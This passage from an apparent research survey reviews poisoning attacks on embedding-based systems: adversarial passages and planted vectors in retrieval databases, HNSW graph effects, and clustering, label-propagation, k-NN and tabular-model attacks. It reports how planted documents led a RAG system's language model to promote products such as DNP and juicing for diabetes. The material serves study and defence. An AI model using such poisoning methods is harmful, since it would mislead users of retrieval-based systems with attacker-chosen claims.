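Most retrieval systems accept documents, so an attacker can control an entry's position only through its wording. Some databases also accept ready-made vectors, and an attacker who can write to one of these can attach any text to any vector. Li and colleagues point out that the attacker can then write something fluent and plausible, because the wording no longer affects the position.

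Planted vectors disappear if the operator re-encodes all the stored texts with a new model. Planted texts stay in the collection, but they may stop working because the attacker tuned them to the old encoder.

### Texts aimed at groups of questions

Early attacks on text search edited a passage to change its rank for one or a few queries. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, instead built passages to be retrieved for unseen questions. They used k-means to group training questions by their embeddings, then made one 50-token passage for each group.

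Each passage started as a random text from the collection. At each of 5,000 steps, the attack picked a token and used the encoder's gradients to estimate which replacement would most increase the average inner product between the passage's vector p and the vectors q₁, ..., qₙ of the questions in the group. This average is

(1/n) Σ qᵢ · p = q̄ · p,

where q̄ is the mean of the question vectors. The method therefore aims at the centre of a group of queries, as Zhang and colleagues later did with images.

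The table shows how often at least one planted passage appeared in the top 20 results for new questions from Natural Questions (NQ), a dataset with 2.6 million passages.

| Encoder | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, trained further on MS MARCO | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% |
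| DPR, trained on NQ | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

Contriever was trained without labelled question-passage pairs, unlike the other encoders. Further training on such pairs almost eliminated the effect of a single planted passage, but not the effect of 50. With 500 planted passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, the attack succeeded on at least half of the questions for every encoder in the table.

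The attacker needs many sample questions, which *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) describes as access to a complete training set of queries. The questions don't have to come from the target collection, though. Zhong and colleagues built 50 passages from NQ questions and put them into other collections searched with Contriever. At least one of the passages appeared in the top 20 results for 94.1% of questions about finance and 69.6% of queries in ArguAna, a collection of arguments.

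The attack rarely worked on encoders other than the one it was built for. Passages built for Contriever succeeded on fewer than 0.5% of questions with a further-trained version of Contriever, and on none with unrelated encoders. They also failed against BM25, which ranks texts by the words they share with the query. The passages evidently exploit the geometry of one encoder, since a text that was simply relevant to many questions should have worked on several encoders.

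The planted passages also have to carry the attacker's message. When Zhong and colleagues began each passage with a fixed sentence about a government conspiracy, the success rate on Contriever fell to 11.7% with one passage and 59.6% with ten.

### Vectors at the centre of every cluster

The Black-Hole Attack of Li and colleagues plants vectors directly in the database. In the main experiment, they divided each database into more than 3,000 clusters and planted vectors very close to each cluster's centre. The planted vectors made up 1% of the database.

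The experiments tested three text encoders with 3,000 queries per dataset. The table shows results under exact search, which compares each query with every stored vector. Each cell gives MO@10, the average share of the top ten results that were planted vectors, followed by the share of queries that returned at least one planted vector.

| Dataset | Contriever | BGE | GTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0%, 93.4% | 72.7%, 94.4% | 68.1%, 90.4% |
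| NQ | 52.9%, 72.6% | 57.9%, 80.3% | 47.2%, 69.9% |
| MSMARCO | 54.9%, 72.1% | 29.6%, 46.2% | 30.5%, 48.1% |

When the attack worked on a query, planted vectors usually filled most of the list of ten results. With BGE on MSMARCO, fewer than half of the queries returned a planted vector, but those that did returned 6.4 on average. Li and colleagues report an average rank of 7.42 for the first planted vector. If that figure covered only successful queries, it would leave room for at most 3.6 planted vectors on average, so they probably counted each failed query as rank 11. In that case, the first planted vector's average rank in successful queries is about 3.3.

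A budget of 1% is about 52,000 vectors for HotpotQA, 26,000 for NQ and 88,000 for MSMARCO, based on the collection sizes that Zhong and colleagues give. Most clusters contained 500 to 1,000 stored vectors, so an even spread would give each cluster five to ten planted ones, roughly enough to fill a top ten. This would explain why raising the budget to 1.5% increased MO@10 by less than half a percentage point. With a budget of 0.1%, MO@10 with Contriever was 41.3% on HotpotQA, 17.2% on NQ and 15.2% on MSMARCO.

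The text attack reached more questions with far fewer entries. On NQ with Contriever, 50 passages reached the top 20 for 99.4% of questions, while some 26,000 planted vectors reached the top ten for 72.6%. The longer list accounts for some of the difference, but Zhong and colleagues also aimed at questions, whereas Li and colleagues aimed at documents. The similarity measure may matter too. Zhong and colleagues ranked passages by inner product, which scales with vector length, so a passage with an unusually long vector has an advantage. Li and colleagues used cosine similarity, which ignores length.

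The Black-Hole Attack depends heavily on clustering. When Li and colleagues planted the whole 1% near the centre of the entire database, these vectors took only about 30% of the top-ten places. When they used many clusters but estimated each centre from only one sampled vector, MO@10 stayed below 2%. The attack was also weaker for queries with very similar documents nearby, since those documents could still be closer to the query than the cluster's centre was.

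The attack's results also depend on the encoder's geometry. Li and colleagues repeated the attack on three older collections of image and text vectors with only 96 to 128 dimensions, and MO@10 was between 11.0% and 26.1%. This agrees with the theory that central points become stronger hubs in higher dimensions, although these vectors also differ from modern text embeddings in other ways.

### Less access and a changing database

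Li and colleagues considered attackers with four levels of access. The first three rows of the table use HotpotQA and Contriever.

| What the attacker can obtain | Vectors used to find the centres | MO@10 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole database | All stored vectors | 77.0% |
| Part of the database | 10% of the stored vectors | 61.9% |
| The same encoder | Queries from public datasets | 93.4% |
| A public dataset of ready-made vectors | The downloaded vectors | 71.1% to 75.5% on three other datasets |

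In the first three cases, the attacker also needs a way to write vectors into the database. In the fourth, the attacker uploads an altered copy of a public dataset and waits for someone to index it, which requires neither access to the victim's system nor a copy of the encoder. The experiment shows that the altered dataset would be harmful, but not whether a hosting site or a user would notice thousands of extra entries.

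A partial export was less useful on the other datasets. With 10% of the vectors, MO@10 was 26.4% on NQ and 19.3% on MSMARCO, compared with 52.1% and 54.8% with all of them. The 10% leak gave about a third of the full effect on MSMARCO, although Li and colleagues say that it gives more than half.

Deleting up to half of the original vectors after the attack made it slightly stronger by removing competitors. Adding documents from other datasets, up to half the original size, reduced MO@10 by only 1% on MSMARCO, but on HotpotQA it fell to 33%, less than half its earlier value. Li and colleagues call the effect of insertion limited, which is hard to accept for HotpotQA.

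The attack also worked on a much larger database, MS MARCO v2, which holds 138 million documents. MO@10 was 64.0% when the attacker used the stored vectors and 81.5% when the attacker used public queries. If the budget was again 1%, the attacker planted about 1.4 million vectors. In that case, the test shows that the attack works on a larger database when the number of planted vectors grows with it. It does not show that a fixed number of vectors can dominate a larger database.

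### Centres built from public queries

An attacker who can't export the database can collect queries from public datasets, encode them with the victim's encoder, and plant vectors at the centres of the resulting clusters. Li and colleagues tried this on 14 datasets. MO@10 exceeded 30% on ten of them and reached 98.3% on Climate-FEVER, a climate fact-checking dataset.

On several datasets, including HotpotQA, this worked better than using the victim's own documents. Queries tend to be short questions or phrases, and their embeddings lie in a somewhat different region from those of the longer documents that answer them. A vector at the centre of some queries can therefore be closer to a new query than any document is. The modality gap may give hub images a similar advantage.

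The attack largely failed on SCIDOCS, Quora, TREC-COVID and ArguAna. Li and colleagues attribute this to overlap between queries and documents, which had an average cosine similarity of 0.594 to 0.949, depending on the dataset. On Quora, for example, both the queries and the stored items are questions, so a query often has a very close genuine neighbour. Zhang and colleagues' hubs also rarely ranked first when users searched for photographs using other photographs.

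However, overlap doesn't make a collection safe. Zhong and colleagues built 50 passages from NQ questions, and at least one of them reached the top 20 for 97.2% of Quora queries and 90.0% of TREC-COVID queries. By contrast, a high MO@10 requires planted vectors to fill much of a shorter list. Genuine neighbours may fill most of a list and still leave room for a planted entry.

### How HNSW builds and walks its graph

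With HNSW, a search can return a planted entry only if it reaches that entry by following links.

HNSW builds its graph one vector at a time. For each new vector, it searches the existing graph for nearby candidates and goes through them from nearest to furthest, adding links up to a fixed limit. It skips a candidate that is closer to a neighbour already chosen than to the new vector, which keeps the links from all going to one tight group. *Worst-case Performance of Popular Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Implementations* (Indyk and Xu, 2023) describes a general form of this rule.

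In the bottom layer, the search keeps a list of the closest entries found so far, up to a set length called the search budget. It repeatedly takes the closest unexplored entry on the list, measures the distance from the query to each entry linked to that one, adds those linked entries to the list, and drops the furthest entries if the list is too long. The search ends when it has explored every entry on the list.

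A small example shows how this can miss the nearest entry. Put the query at (0, 0) and store three points: A at (−2, 0), B at (−0.5, 2) and a planted point T at (1, 0). T is nearest to the query, at a distance of 1, followed by A at 2 and B at about 2.06. A is 2.5 from B and 3 from T, so it links to B first. It then skips T, because T is closer to B (2.5) than to A.

Suppose the search starts at A with a budget of one. It follows the link to B, finds that B is further from the query than A, drops B and returns A without ever measuring the distance to T. With a budget of two, it keeps B on the list, follows B's link to T and finds the right answer.

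### Whether the index protects the database

Li and colleagues repeated their main attack with HNSW and two indexes that search only the most promising clusters of the database. None gave useful protection. In all nine combinations of dataset and encoder, planted vectors took 0.7 to 5 percentage points more of the top ten with HNSW than with exact search. They also varied the search budget from 16 to 256 and the limit on links from 4 to 64 on HotpotQA with Contriever, and the result stayed within 10% of the exact-search value.

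The linking rule suggests why a cluster's centre is easy to reach. In the earlier example of four unit vectors at right angles to one another, each vector is closer to one planted at their mean than to the other three. The rule therefore links each original vector to the planted vector and skips the other three, because they are closer to the planted vector than to the one being linked. Every path between the original four then passes through the planted vector. In a real cluster, a planted centre could similarly attract searches and replace links between genuine documents.

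Daliri, Daneshvaramoli and colleagues (2026) provide indirect support for this in *On Worst-Case Guarantees for Graph-Based Vector Search*. They added k-means centres to a different graph index, DiskANN, as waypoints that the search could pass through but not return. The waypoints improved DiskANN's performance on several standard datasets. The Black-Hole Attack puts entries in similar positions, but the search can return those entries.

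*Poisoning the Neighborhood* reports that HNSW weakened an earlier attack, Topic-FlipRAG, which edits documents so that they appear in the results for many questions on one topic. Among the questions used to build the attack, the share that returned a planted document was 8.6 percentage points lower with HNSW than with exact search in a collection of 500,000 documents, and 17.4 points lower in a collection of one million.

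The two findings are compatible because the attacks differ in the number and position of their entries. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* used 40 or 60 documents per topic. In a collection of a million entries, the Black-Hole Attack's 1% budget would allow 10,000, spread over all the clusters. With that many, a search that misses one planted vector will probably find another nearby. With only 40 documents, sometimes just one is close enough to the query, and HNSW may not reach it. The documents also have to pass through the encoder, so they may not be at the centre of a cluster.

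Neither paper reports an experiment that would separate these explanations, such as planting 40 vectors at cluster centres or planting 10,000 ordinary texts. It would also help to know how often the same index missed genuine neighbours, since an index that misses one in ten should also miss some planted ones.

Collection size reduced the older attacks' success much more than the choice of index did. With 40 planted documents and an HNSW index, Topic-FlipRAG's success rate on new questions fell from 93.7% in a collection of 10,000 documents to 9.2% in one of 500,000. Competition with genuine documents probably caused most of this drop, since HNSW accounted for a far smaller loss in the direct comparison.

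### A text attack designed for HNSW

*Poisoning the Neighborhood* also introduces a text attack that takes account of the graph. The attacker knows that the victim uses HNSW but has no access to its index or encoder. A language model writes 1,500 questions on the chosen topic, and a substitute encoder groups them. The attacker then has a language model write documents for the separate groups, called Satellites, and two or four broader ones, called Hubs, that combine terms from all the groups. (These Hubs did not have an unusually high in-degree, so the name is misleading.)

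The Hubs are meant to link the Satellites so that a search that reaches one planted document can continue to others. The researchers found that all the planted documents formed one connected group in the index. At a search budget of 16, a search that reached one of 40 planted documents went on to visit about 26 more on average. But the documents shared a topic and promoted the same product, so many of them might have been linked even without the Hubs.

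The new attack planted 40 documents in a collection of 2 million Wikipedia documents, and at least one of them ranked in the top five for 72.5% of new questions. The two older attacks reached at most 6.0% in a collection of this size, even with 60 planted documents. On real user questions the new attack reached 59.2%, although there were only about 77 such questions per topic.

Forty Satellites alone reached 56.3% of questions at a search budget of 16, while 40 documents that included Hubs reached 65.9%. Under exact search, the Hubs added only 0.7 points, so nearly all of the 9.6-point gain depended on HNSW. At a budget of 256, the gain specific to HNSW shrank to 0.7 points.

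Most of the attack's advantage therefore comes from writing documents for many different kinds of question. The graph structure helps noticeably when the search is narrow but very little when it is thorough. A larger search budget would remove the hubs' added benefit, but it would also find more planted documents overall. With 60 planted documents, the share of questions affected rose from 68.5% at a budget of 16 to 74.1% at 256.

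### Worst cases for graph search

Someone who chooses the data can make graph search fail much more severely. Indyk and Xu built two-dimensional datasets of 100,000 to 2 million points in which the five nearest neighbours of a query are very hard to reach. Most of the points form a large block away from the query. Two smaller blocks each contain about a tenth of the points, and only the one further from the query has links to the nearest neighbours. A search that reaches the closer block explores all of it before trying the other, because every point in the closer block is nearer to the query.

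HNSW found only 10% of the five nearest neighbours on average with a search budget equal to a tenth of the dataset. For a million points, that is a budget of 100,000, while most of the tests in *Poisoning the Neighborhood* used 128.

Indyk and Xu could prove a guarantee for only one method, a version of DiskANN that considers every other point when choosing a point's links. The guarantee requires data with a low intrinsic dimension, and building the index took several hundred hours for datasets larger than 100,000 points. At the usual setting, the guarantee also allows the search to return a point about three times as far away as the true nearest neighbour. In high-dimensional embeddings, where distances are similar, almost every stored vector could fall within that limit.

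Daliri and colleagues prove more generally that, in the worst case, every standard graph method, including HNSW, must examine a number of points proportional to the size of the database, even to find an approximate answer. Their example uses vectors at right angles to one another with lengths a₁ < a₂ < ... < aₙ. The squared distance between the i-th and j-th vectors is aᵢ² + aⱼ², so the shortest vector is the nearest neighbour of all the others, the second shortest is the next nearest, and so on. If the query is a copy of a stored vector, the search reaches the other vectors in the same order whichever vector was copied.

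The shortest vector in this example is the strongest possible hub, yet finding it does not help the search choose where to go next. Munyampirwa and colleagues' hypothesis that hubs form a highway for searches must therefore depend on how ordinary data are arranged. The example also needs as many dimensions as there are vectors, far more than real embeddings have.

These worst cases offer defenders little reassurance. Indyk and Xu stress that the same indexes work well on standard benchmarks, and a graph search that misses a planted entry could just as easily miss the correct document. They leave open whether someone could cause similar failures on real datasets by choosing the queries.

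### From search results to answers

In retrieval-augmented generation, a planted entry does harm if it changes what the language model writes. Li and colleagues attacked the database behind LongRAG, a question-answering system, and measured the system's F1 score, which reflects how closely the words of an answer match the correct answer. The score fell from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA, from 44.5 to 33.3 on 2WikiMQA and from 23.2 to 7.5 on MuSiQue.

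LongRAG's F1 score on HotpotQA fell by less than a third, although planted vectors had taken more than two thirds of the top-ten places in the search tests. The language model may have used the remaining genuine passages or answered from what it learned in training. F1 doesn't measure whether the wrong answers repeated the attacker's claims.

*Poisoning the Neighborhood* tested planted documents that promoted one product or practice for each of eight topics, such as juicing for diabetes and payday loans for people in debt. With 40 planted documents among 2 million, the system retrieved at least one for 72.5% of questions, and 40.7% of the answers to those questions promoted the product. Overall, 29.5% of answers promoted it. Without any retrieved documents, the same model, Llama 3.1-8B, mentioned the products in only 0.66% of answers.

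An automatic keyword test determined which answers counted, and its results closely matched the judgments of three people on a sample of 400. The test didn't require the product to be the main recommendation. For example, when asked which drug to start with for type 2 diabetes, the system correctly named metformin, then added that juicing could complement it and might delay the need for other drugs. In one of the more dangerous answers, the system recommended DNP as the best fat burner, citing the planted claims about weight loss.

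Making a document persuasive made it harder to retrieve. The attack normally required each document to present the product as the cause of the benefits it described. Dropping this requirement raised the share of questions that retrieved a planted document from 72.5% to 88.2%, but lowered the share of answers that promoted the product from 29.5% to 20.6%.

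## Experiments on clustering and prediction from neighbours

A search engine answers each query from that query's own neighbours, whereas a clustering algorithm uses the distances among all the items at once. An attacker who changes one item can therefore change how unaltered items are clustered. Some methods of prediction from neighbours have the same weakness, while others treat each item separately.

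### One altered sample moves a boundary

Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra (2019), in *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms*, altered a single sample so that other, unaltered samples, which they call spill-over samples, changed cluster. The attack works on two clusters at a time. It takes the sample in the first cluster closest to the centre of the second, then searches for a change to it that makes as many samples as possible switch clusters.

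To score a possible change, the attacker runs the clustering again and checks which pairs of samples have stopped or started sharing a cluster. If s of the n samples switch clusters, s(n − s) pairs change, so the score rises with s until half the samples have switched. Because the score rises in jumps, the attacker can't use gradients, so Chhabra and colleagues used a search method that needs only the scores. The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's clustering algorithm but must see the clusters it produces for each trial.

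The altered sample also has to look ordinary, because a defender could delete an outlier. Chhabra and colleagues measured how ordinary a sample is by its "depth", 1/(1 + D²), where D is its distance from the mean after adjusting for the spread of the data. For data with many features, they calculated the depth for each feature separately, added it up over the clusters and kept the lowest value. They required the altered sample to be deeper than at least 10% of the data. This check can miss strange combinations of features, such as an image that has an ordinary brightness at every pixel but doesn't look like any real digit.

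Their theorem concerns k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre, the centre being the mean of the cluster's points. The proof takes a point x on the side of the first cluster that faces the second, and moves it exactly to the second cluster's centre. That centre stays in place, because adding a point at the mean doesn't change the mean. But the first cluster has lost a point on one side, so its centre c₁ moves away from x's old position by

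(x − c₁)/(n₁ − 1),

where n₁ is the original number of points in the cluster. The boundary lies halfway between the two centres, so it moves too, and any point that it passes joins the second cluster.

For example, suppose the first cluster has 101 points and its centre at 0, the second has its centre at 10, and x is at 4. Moving x to 10 shifts the first centre to −0.04 and the boundary from 5 to 4.98. Any point between 4.98 and 5 then changes cluster.

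The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a point exists, because this narrow strip may contain no data. More data doesn't obviously help the attacker. Doubling the number of points halves the strip's width but doubles the density of points, so the expected number inside it stays about the same. The effect can still grow, because each point that switches clusters moves both centres again.

A second theorem is meant to cover an attacker who knows the victim's distance measure only approximately. Its proof shows that the difference between a point's distances to the two centres is greater than some negative number. The point switches clusters only if the difference is negative, so the proof leaves spill-over possible under the true distance but doesn't establish it.

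The experiments used small datasets with two clusters each.

| Data | Clustering method | Size of the first cluster | Samples that switched, including the altered one |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI digits, 4 to 1 | Ward | 181 | 24 |
| UCI digits, 9 to 8 | Ward | 164 | 21 |
| MNIST digits, 4 to 1 | Ward | 192 | 11 |
| MNIST digits, 3 to 2 | Ward | 176 | 2 |
| Wheat seeds, Rosa to Kama | k-means | 79 | 2 |
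| Hand postures, grabbing to pointing | k-means | 209 | 5 |

With k-means, the attack changed the cluster assignments of only one unaltered seed and four unaltered hand postures. Ward's method was usually more vulnerable. It starts with every sample in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger least increases the variance within clusters. Changing one merger can therefore move a whole subgroup into the other cluster, which may explain why altering a single image also moved 23 others.

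All these points consisted of raw features: pixel values, measurements of seeds, and the positions of markers on a glove. The argument about k-means uses only means and distances, so it also holds for embeddings. The attacker would then have to alter an input so that its embedding landed near the centre of the other cluster. Sabour and colleagues moved the embeddings of images very close to those of chosen guide images, which suggests that this is feasible with access to the encoder. But if each altered item moves only a few others in a large collection, an attacker would need many such items to do much damage.

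### Networks that assign clusters

Traditional clustering works poorly on complicated photographs, so newer systems train a neural network, without labels, to give each image a probability of belonging to each cluster. In *On the Robustness of Deep Clustering Models*, Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra (2022) attacked six of these models, which all work on learned representations. The networks stay fixed after training and assign each image separately, so altering one image can't change another's cluster, and the damage comes from altering every image in the test set.

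Like the Relational Geometry Attack, this attack trains a generator to produce the perturbations. The generator's loss rewards a large distance between the cluster probabilities before and after the perturbation, and penalises perturbations above a set length. A second network learns to distinguish altered images from originals, which pushes the generator to keep its changes realistic.

Chhabra and colleagues call their attack black-box because the attacker sees only the model's output probabilities. But the usual way to train a generator like theirs requires the model's gradients, so query access alone might not be enough. They also describe the number of queries as minimal, although the generator needed between 2,150 and 11,360 batches of 256 images, or roughly 550,000 to 2.9 million images. The trained generator needs no further queries for similar images.

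The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. Accuracy is the share of images in the right cluster, under the best matching of clusters to classes. Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much information the clusters give about the classes, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) compares pairs of images and corrects for agreement by chance.

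| Model | Accuracy, before and after | NMI, before and after | ARI, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.79, 0.10 | 0.70, 0.01 | 0.64, 0.00 |
| MiCE | 0.83, 0.44 | 0.73, 0.20 | 0.69, 0.12 |
| NNM | 0.84, 0.41 | 0.75, 0.30 | 0.71, 0.09 |
| SCAN | 0.82, 0.48 | 0.71, 0.27 | 0.66, 0.06 |
| SPICE | 0.92, 0.36 | 0.85, 0.23 | 0.84, 0.10 |
| RUC | 0.90, 0.33 | 0.83, 0.26 | 0.81, 0.08 |

CC's final accuracy of 0.10 is what a model would score by putting every image in the same cluster. Chhabra and colleagues found that most altered images ended up in a few clusters. For example, SPICE put most of one set of altered photographs into the cluster that had previously held cats. This looks like the effect of a hub, but the researchers measured only cluster membership. The images' representations may have crowded together or spread out over one large region that the model assigns to cats.

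RUC is meant to defend SCAN by retraining it to resist altered images. Defeating RUC usually took a larger perturbation, but an adaptive attack, in which a generator learned from the defended model's outputs, still cut RUC's accuracy to 0.33.

The other defence was SSD, a detector that looks for images whose learned representations lie unusually far from those of normal data. In tests on three datasets, in which each image had a 50% chance of being altered, it caught 11.69%, 19.41% and 11.71% of the altered images. These rates are low even though the attack wasn't designed to evade SSD. They are hard to interpret without a false-positive rate, because a detector that flagged a random 12% of images would do about as well on two of the datasets.

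Chhabra and colleagues then attacked Face++, a commercial service that groups the photographs in an album by person. Face++ returns only the final groups, so they trained the CC model on the same face dataset, built perturbations against that model, and uploaded the altered photographs. Each of the ten tests used ten photographs of each of 28 people, and the average NMI fell from about 0.97 to about 0.62.

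With so many small groups, NMI is well above zero even by chance. Sorting the 280 photographs at random into 28 groups of ten would score about 0.37. The attack therefore moved Face++ a little over halfway from its normal performance to random grouping, a substantial effect for an attack built on a different model.

Face++ is also the only system in these experiments that sorts a whole album, so altered photographs might have disrupted the grouping of unaltered ones. The test couldn't detect this effect because all 280 photographs were altered. Altering one person's ten photographs and checking how Face++ grouped the other 270 would have shown whether the effect occurs in a real service.

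### Wrong labels that spread

In graph-based semi-supervised learning, a few points have labels and an algorithm spreads them to the rest along a similarity graph. Liu, Si and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning*, attacked one such method, label propagation. It links every pair of points with a weight of exp(−γ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²), which falls with distance at a rate set by γ. Labelled points keep their labels of +1 or −1, and each unlabelled point gets a score equal to the weighted average of the other points' scores. The sign of that score is the predicted label.

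Suppose three unlabelled points each have a link of weight 1 to the same point labelled +1, and links with a total weight of 0.1 to points labelled −1. Each then has a score of (1 − 0.1)/1.1, or about 0.82. If an attacker flips that point's label to −1, all three scores become −1. Links among the three points don't prevent this, because their scores are equal and averaging equal scores doesn't change them.

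For a full dataset, the scores are

ŷ = Ky, with K = (D − S)⁻¹R,

where y holds the known labels, S the link weights among the unlabelled points, R their link weights to the labelled points, and the diagonal matrix D each unlabelled point's total link weight. Every row of K adds up to one, and flipping label j changes the score of point i by 2Kᵢⱼ. The sum of column j therefore measures how much influence one label has over all the predictions, much as a column sum in a matrix of softened neighbour lists describes an item's in-degree. With 50 labels and 26,000 points, the average label accounts for about 520 predictions.

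When the labels are continuous and the attacker can change them only by a limited L2 norm, the best attack follows the direction that K amplifies most, which can be found with standard linear algebra. This solution is exact if the attacker uses the method's original predictions in place of the unknown true values. On the cadata dataset, changing the labels by about 8% of their L2 norm raised the typical prediction error from 0.2 to 0.3.

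Choosing which +1 and −1 labels to flip is NP-hard, as is optimal poisoning of a k-NN classifier. The simplest practical method is a greedy one that repeatedly flips whichever label does the most damage. Liu and colleagues also developed a method that gives every label a probability of being flipped, adjusts them together by gradient descent, and then flips the labels with the highest probabilities. It beat the greedy method when the attacker could flip many labels.

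The damage was severe when there were few labels. On handwritten 1s and 7s, flipping three labels cut accuracy from 98.46% to 50%, the level of random guessing. The paper's abstract gives a lower figure of two flips among 50 labels. With 1,000 labels, reaching about 50% error took five flips for the digits and about 30 for a text dataset.

The attacker needed little inside knowledge. Using the method's own predictions instead of the true labels made almost no difference. In another test, the attacker's estimate of γ was an eighth of the true value, and the error after the attack was 0.218, compared with 0.223 when the attacker used the true value.

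Targeting the best-connected points worked much less well. Liu and colleagues flipped the labels of points with the greatest total link weight or the highest PageRank, which also depends on how well connected a point's neighbours are, and neither method did much damage. A natural hub is not necessarily the best target for label poisoning, because it may have many other labelled points nearby that limit its influence, while a less central point may supply the only label for a large region.

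These experiments used raw features and left the graph unchanged, so the attack corrupts only the information that spreads through the neighbour structure. *Influence-Driven Data Poisoning in Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Classifiers* (2020) also introduces a label-flipping attack and notes that the attacker doesn't need to know the features. Liu and colleagues instead suggest moving a labelled point away from the region it influences and moving points with the opposite label closer. They also optimised feature changes on the digits and reported how the changes were distributed over the points, but did not report the resulting accuracy.

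The same formula gives the scores if the links come from distances between embeddings. An attacker could then alter an image so that its embedding becomes a hub, and also give the image a wrong label. None of these experiments tested that combination.

### Attacking a vote among 75 neighbours

A k-NN classifier counts votes among an input's neighbours, which gives an attacker no gradients to use. For this reason, researchers had proposed a defence called Deep k-NN. It finds an input's neighbours in every layer of a neural network and adds up their votes. In *AdvKNN*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a small extra network to predict how the votes would divide among the classes. This network is differentiable, so an attacker can use its gradients to alter the image.

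For a real vote with class shares pᵢ and predicted shares qᵢ, the main part of the training loss is

Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ).

This has the same form as the softened graph loss but compares shares of votes instead of individual neighbours. A second term, with a weight of 0.3, rewards the extra network for predicting the winning class.

The attacker knew the network, the training data and k, which was 75. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly after an attack in many small steps, first without the extra network and then with it.

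| Dataset | k-NN on one layer: no attack, ordinary attack, AdvKNN | Deep k-NN: no attack, ordinary attack, AdvKNN |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 98.98, 2.14, 1.03 | 98.89, 16.80, 5.97 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 88.37, 15.26, 9.28 | 90.35, 17.90, 10.23 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 89.87, 5.82, 7.54 | 90.28, 16.28, 12.88 |

Most of the damage came from the ordinary attack, which does not use the neighbours. It targets the network's own classifier, but evidently also moves the image's representation in the inner layers, which changes its neighbours. AdvKNN usually made the attack stronger, especially against Deep k-NN, but made it slightly weaker against the one-layer vote on FashionMNIST.

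These label changes also imply large changes in the neighbour lists. If all 75 neighbours of an image originally have the correct label and a wrong label then wins the vote, at most 37 of the original neighbours can remain, an overlap of 0.49 or less. The other items' lists aren't affected, because the classifier compares the altered image with the stored training images without adding it to them.

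Nearest neighbours were much more robust to attacks in Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's experiment, which measured distances between raw images. The attacks and budgets differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that the learned representations made the attack easier.

Deep k-NN also gives each prediction a credibility score, which compares the agreement among the image's neighbours with the agreement found for a set of clean images. In one test on MNIST, rejecting every image with a score below 0.5 removed 71.42% of the altered images but also 47.54% of the unaltered ones.

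### Models that predict from rows in a table

A tabular foundation model receives a table in which some rows have labels, and predicts the labels of the others without further training. The labelled rows, called the context, play a similar role to the stored points of a k-NN classifier, so altering one row can affect every prediction. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) worked out how three of these models use the context, then designed attacks based on what they found.

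TabPFNv2 behaves as if it takes a vote among the context rows, weighted by attention in one late layer. When Biloš and colleagues computed this vote directly, it was 80.4% accurate, compared with 85.4% for the full model. When they forced that layer to give every row equal attention, the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, about the accuracy of always choosing the most common label. A similar vote approximates Mitra's behaviour, but less closely.

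TabICLv2 behaves differently. Choosing the class with the nearest average final representation gave 85.4%, compared with 86.4% for the full model. An attention-weighted vote reached only 47.0%.

Biloš and colleagues predicted that a model that votes would lose accuracy when the rows with the most attention had wrong labels, and that one that uses class averages would lose accuracy when distances lost their scale. They tested these predictions on 24 datasets. For comparison, they trained two ordinary models, XGBoost (which combines decision trees) and a small neural network, on the same altered data. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost.

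| Change to the data | TabPFNv2 | TabICLv2 | Mitra | XGBoost | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the labels of "hub" rows | 3.9 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| Plant a mislabelled row at a class's centre | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Flip labels near the class boundary | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Replace each value with its rank in the column | 8.0 | 10.1 | 0.4 | 7.6 | 4.3 |
| Shrink the main directions of variance and enlarge the rest | 8.3 | 5.0 | 8.9 | 11.1 | 10.2 |

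Biloš and colleagues conclude that the hub and rank attacks exploit the way TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 use neighbours, because both models lost more than the small network did. The evidence is weak for the hub attack, where the differences are about a percentage point or less, the confidence intervals overlap widely, and XGBoost, which doesn't use a vote among neighbours, lost more than any of the foundation models.

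Some of the damage from the rank attack may come from how it assigned ranks, for example to equal values. Decision trees depend only on the order of the values in a column, and XGBoost lost nothing under another change that preserved this order. If the ranks had also preserved it consistently, XGBoost should have lost almost nothing here too, but it lost 7.6 points. On 16 datasets with categorical columns, in which many values are equal, TabPFNv2 lost 17.2 points and TabICLv2 lost 21.0. Mitra lost very little on the 24 datasets, which Biloš and colleagues attribute to an early step that already bases its inputs on the order of the values.

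A mislabelled row at the centre of a class had almost no effect, unlike the vectors that the Black-Hole Attack plants at cluster centres. That attack targets search, where a planted vector only has to appear among the results. A mislabelled row changes a vote only if it outweighs the correctly labelled rows nearby, and it moves a class average only slightly because it is one row among many.

The "hub" rows were those with the smallest average distance to their neighbours in the original table, so they lay in dense regions but didn't necessarily have a high in-degree. They may not have received the most attention either, because the models vote and average in a learned space. Distances between TabPFNv2's representations one layer earlier explained about 48% of the variation in its attention, compared with 22% for distances between the original rows. Flipping the labels of the rows that receive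 the most attention would test the prediction about voting more directly.

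## Measurements of representation geometry under attack

An attack on a network's labels usually changes its representations too, as the ordinary attack in the AdvKNN experiments did. A change in the shape of the representations therefore doesn't prove that the attacker was targeting that shape.

If altered inputs have unusual geometry, that is only a correlation and does not prove that the geometry made the attack possible. A measurement of the geometry that predicts which attacks will work would be better evidence. The best evidence of cause comes from an intervention, in which researchers change the geometry, keep everything else as similar as they can, and see whether the attacks still succeed.

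### Bars for clusters and loops

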